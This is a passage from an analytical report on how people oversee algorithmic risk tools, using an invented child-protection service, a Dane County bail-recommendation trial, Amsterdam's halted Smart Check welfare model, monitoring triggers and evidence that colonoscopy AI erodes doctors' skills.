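|---|---|---|
| Closed, harm followed | 15 | 19 |
| Closed, no harm followed | 777 | 823 |
| Visited | 208 | 158 |

We can't tell how many visits were needless, but because a computer assigned the reports at random, both groups should contain about the same number of harmless ones. Assessors who saw the score closed 46 more of these, so they must have ordered 46 fewer needless visits. They also missed four more harms, so the score led to a net reduction of 42 errors per 1,000 reports.

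The method requires that the score affect families only through the assessor's decision, a condition an assessor could break by telling a family its score. The method also requires the service to learn of harm that happens after it closes a case. This is harder for a protection service than for a court, which has a record of missed hearings, because the service would have to search hospital or police records for both groups.

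Comparing the tool alone with assessors is harder because no report in the trial follows the tool automatically. Where the assessor and the tool agree, they are right or wrong together, so only disagreements affect the comparison. The outcome shows who was right when the assessor closes a report that the tool flagged, but not when the assessor visits a family that the tool did not flag. For those visits, the researchers calculate the best and worst results the tool could have had, and report a range.

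*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first randomised trial of risk scores for judges. At a first hearing, the judge either released the arrested person on a signature or required cash bail. In a random half of 1,891 cases, the judge saw a recommendation based mainly on age and criminal history.

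The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where it was visible and 69.9% of the cases where it was hidden. An auditor who had only the first figure could have mistaken most of that agreement for reliance. Showing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate.

The tool was usually harsher than the judge when they disagreed, so following it automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail. Which was better overall depends on how bad unnecessary bail is. For violent offences, the data favoured the judge if one unnecessary bail decision was at least 0.35 times as bad as one missed offence. For missed hearings, the threshold was 1.63. Below these thresholds the data were inconclusive, and no ratio the researchers tried clearly favoured the tool.

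These are interim results from one county, and results might differ with other judges or tools. They are still a useful contrast with the invented service, where the tool is more accurate than the people. A service can't tell from published averages which of these situations it is in.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the service wants to know whether a new screen raises the catch rate from 27% to 50%. A common standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size, with a 5% risk of a false positive. For two catch rates p₁ and p₂ with average p, the number of tool errors needed in each group is:

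n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.27 and p₂ = 0.50, n is about 70 errors per group. The tool is wrong in 11.8% of cases, so assessors would have to decide roughly 590 ordinary cases in each group to meet 70 errors. If half of the cases contained planted errors, 140 cases per group would be enough.

That calculation treats every decision as independent, but an assessor who misses one error may be more likely to miss the next. If ten assessors in each group handle seven errors each, and decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the required number of errors rises by a factor of 1 + (7 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.3, to about 91.

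Planted errors also can't show whether the new screen makes assessors reject good advice. Raising the catch rate to 50% would correct about 270 more errors a year, but a rise in wrong overrides from 3.4% to 6.5% would cancel the gain. Detecting that rise takes almost 800 cases per group in which the tool is right. A simulation with 140 cases per group would probably miss it, so the service should add many more of these cases.

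Changes in rare harms take far larger samples to detect. In the invented trial, 1,000 reports per group would give a reasonable chance of detecting the fall in needless visits. Confirming the rise in missed harms from about 15 to 19 per 1,000 would take about 16,000 reports per group, which is more than three years of work for the whole service. Live use alone is so slow to show such a change that it is a poor way to find out whether assessors have begun to overlook danger.

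### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a risk tool more thoroughly than most public bodies do, and then stopped using it. Its welfare department began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening of social assistance applications. Normally, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

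The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

The model turned out to be biased. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed it with the city's help, calculated that the original version wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But 40% of flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% of those on non-Dutch applicants. The city chose the first comparison as its measure of fairness because it reflected the burden of needless investigations on each group. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

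The developers then reweighted the cases in the training data, which removed most of the gap between nationalities. Internal tests suggested the new version was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In 2023 the city used it on nearly 1,600 real applications.

In this pilot, the model flagged more applications than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding those that needed investigation. The bias also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, since more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have fixed the excess, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

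Chance may have played a part. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women were wrongly flagged. Women would then be wrongly flagged 22% more often, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. A summary on openresearch.amsterdam describes the city's bias analysis as inconclusive and says the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives.

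The accounts even disagree about whether anyone screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two. The article republished by the Pulitzer Center states that a person reviewed the same applications. If the city had randomly assigned applications to the old or the new process, the comparison would have been much harder to dispute.

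The city had also planned for human oversight. Under the procedure in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee checked each flag, a second investigated and a third made the decision, with instructions and training to counter automation bias. But the pilot's two main criteria were whether the model was unbiased and whether it detected better than caseworkers did. Neither measured how often the first employee rejected a wrong flag, which determines how many people a biased model harms.

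In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. An advisory council that included benefit recipients had objected in March 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone was disproportionate. No pilot result could have answered that objection, so the city should have settled it before spending about €500,000 on development.

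Stopping the tool was defensible, but it returned applicants to a process that the city's own analysis had found to be biased. A service that suspends a tool should test whatever replaces it to the same standard.

### Monitoring and triggers

Passing every test shows only that the arrangement worked at the time. The invented service could set these limits before launch:

| What the service monitors | Trigger (invented service) | Response |
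|---|---|---|
| Catch rate for missed harms in seeded cases | Below 30% over 12 months | A second assessor reads closures |
| The same rate in one quarter | Fewer than 8 of 50 | Second readings start at once, while managers look for the cause |
| Overrides by group | Assessors cancel flags more often for one group, and blind review does not support them | Two people must agree to cancel |
| Review time | Typical time per file falls below an agreed minimum, and the catch rate falls too | Managers cut caseloads |
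| Flags per month | Below 95 or above 155, when 125 is normal | The developer checks the inputs, and the service suspends scores if the cause is unclear |
| Workload | Reports wait more than two days | Managers add staff or narrow the service's other work |

The triggers need enough data to avoid false alarms. With 50 seeded missed harms a quarter, a team that truly catches 35% would fall below 30% by chance in about one quarter in five. With 200 cases over a year, the chance is only about 6%. The quarterly limit is much lower than 30% because it is meant to detect a collapse in the catch rate. The limits on flags allow for normal monthly variation, and the service can check them immediately, while evidence about outcomes may take months.

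If the audit's 27% figure applies to missed harms, the service already fails the first test. It would have to launch with second readings, though not of every closure. Reading the middle band of unflagged reports twice would take about 583 extra hours a year and cover 215 of the 240 harms the tool misses.

Time per file is a weak signal by itself, since assessors may get faster as they learn where to look. Overrides can also fall because the tool has improved. The table therefore pairs both measures with evidence about whether the decisions were right.

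Lowering the level of intervention should require stronger evidence than raising it, because fewer reviews mean fewer chances to notice a mistake. If reviewers examine n cases and find no missed harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. To show that a band's risk is below 0.2%, the service would need 1,500 careful reviews without a single harm. The low band in the invented example would almost certainly fail this test, because 1,500 of its reports would contain seven or eight harms on average.

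The service should suspend scores when it can't tell whether they are right, for example after it discovers that records have gone to the wrong families. It can't rely on assessors to report a fault, since few participants in the heart-sound experiment noticed even a complete failure. It also needs enough staff to work without the tool. At the audit's rates, assessors working without it would order about 500 more visits a year, or ten a week, and a service without staff for those visits will be tempted to keep using a faulty tool.

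Any supervisor should be able to suspend scores for a day without asking permission, and a named manager can raise the level of human intervention as soon as a trigger is met. Only the director should lower the level or restart a suspended tool, and only after someone outside the team has checked the evidence, because a manager with a backlog has too strong a reason to interpret the figures optimistically.

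### Keeping assessors able to work without the tool

An assessor can catch an error only by recognising the right answer, and that ability may fade with disuse. In the invented service, assessors' first judgement is right in 68% of the cases where the tool is wrong. If that share fell to 50%, they would catch 20% of the tool's errors instead of 27%, even if they trusted the tool no more than before.

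The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight such growths. They looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, so a lack of training did not explain the fall.

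Critics pointed out that other things had changed between the two periods the study compared. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, so doctors could have missed more because they were tired or hurried. Patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not fully account for. Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill, and the doctors might instead have become less attentive when the AI was off. The study is a good reason to measure unaided performance, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the decline.

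As early as 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that operators lose practice in the skills they need when the machine fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that organisations using AI should be responsible for preserving those skills, and should rotate staff to protect their attention. They are writing about AI agents that take many steps by themselves, but an assessor who still reads every file and talks to families probably loses less practice than someone who only approves an agent's actions.

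The obvious remedy is for assessors to work regularly without the tool. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, proposes this by comparison with pilots, who must regularly fly without autopilot. The invented service could use the 500 reports whose scores it withholds to check for drift, which would give each assessor 25 a year, or about one every two weeks. At the audit's rates, assessors would make about 23 more needless visits and miss two fewer harms, which accounts for the 21 extra errors. The practice would therefore distress some families but would not leave more of them in danger.

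Nobody has shown how much practice an assessor needs, or whether 25 cases a year is enough. The service could give half of its assessors twice as many and compare the two groups' first judgements a year later. The result would be imprecise, because 500 cases measure accuracy only to within about three percentage points. A gradual loss of skill could continue for several years before the service could confirm it, which is a reason to start the practice at launch instead of waiting for evidence of decline.
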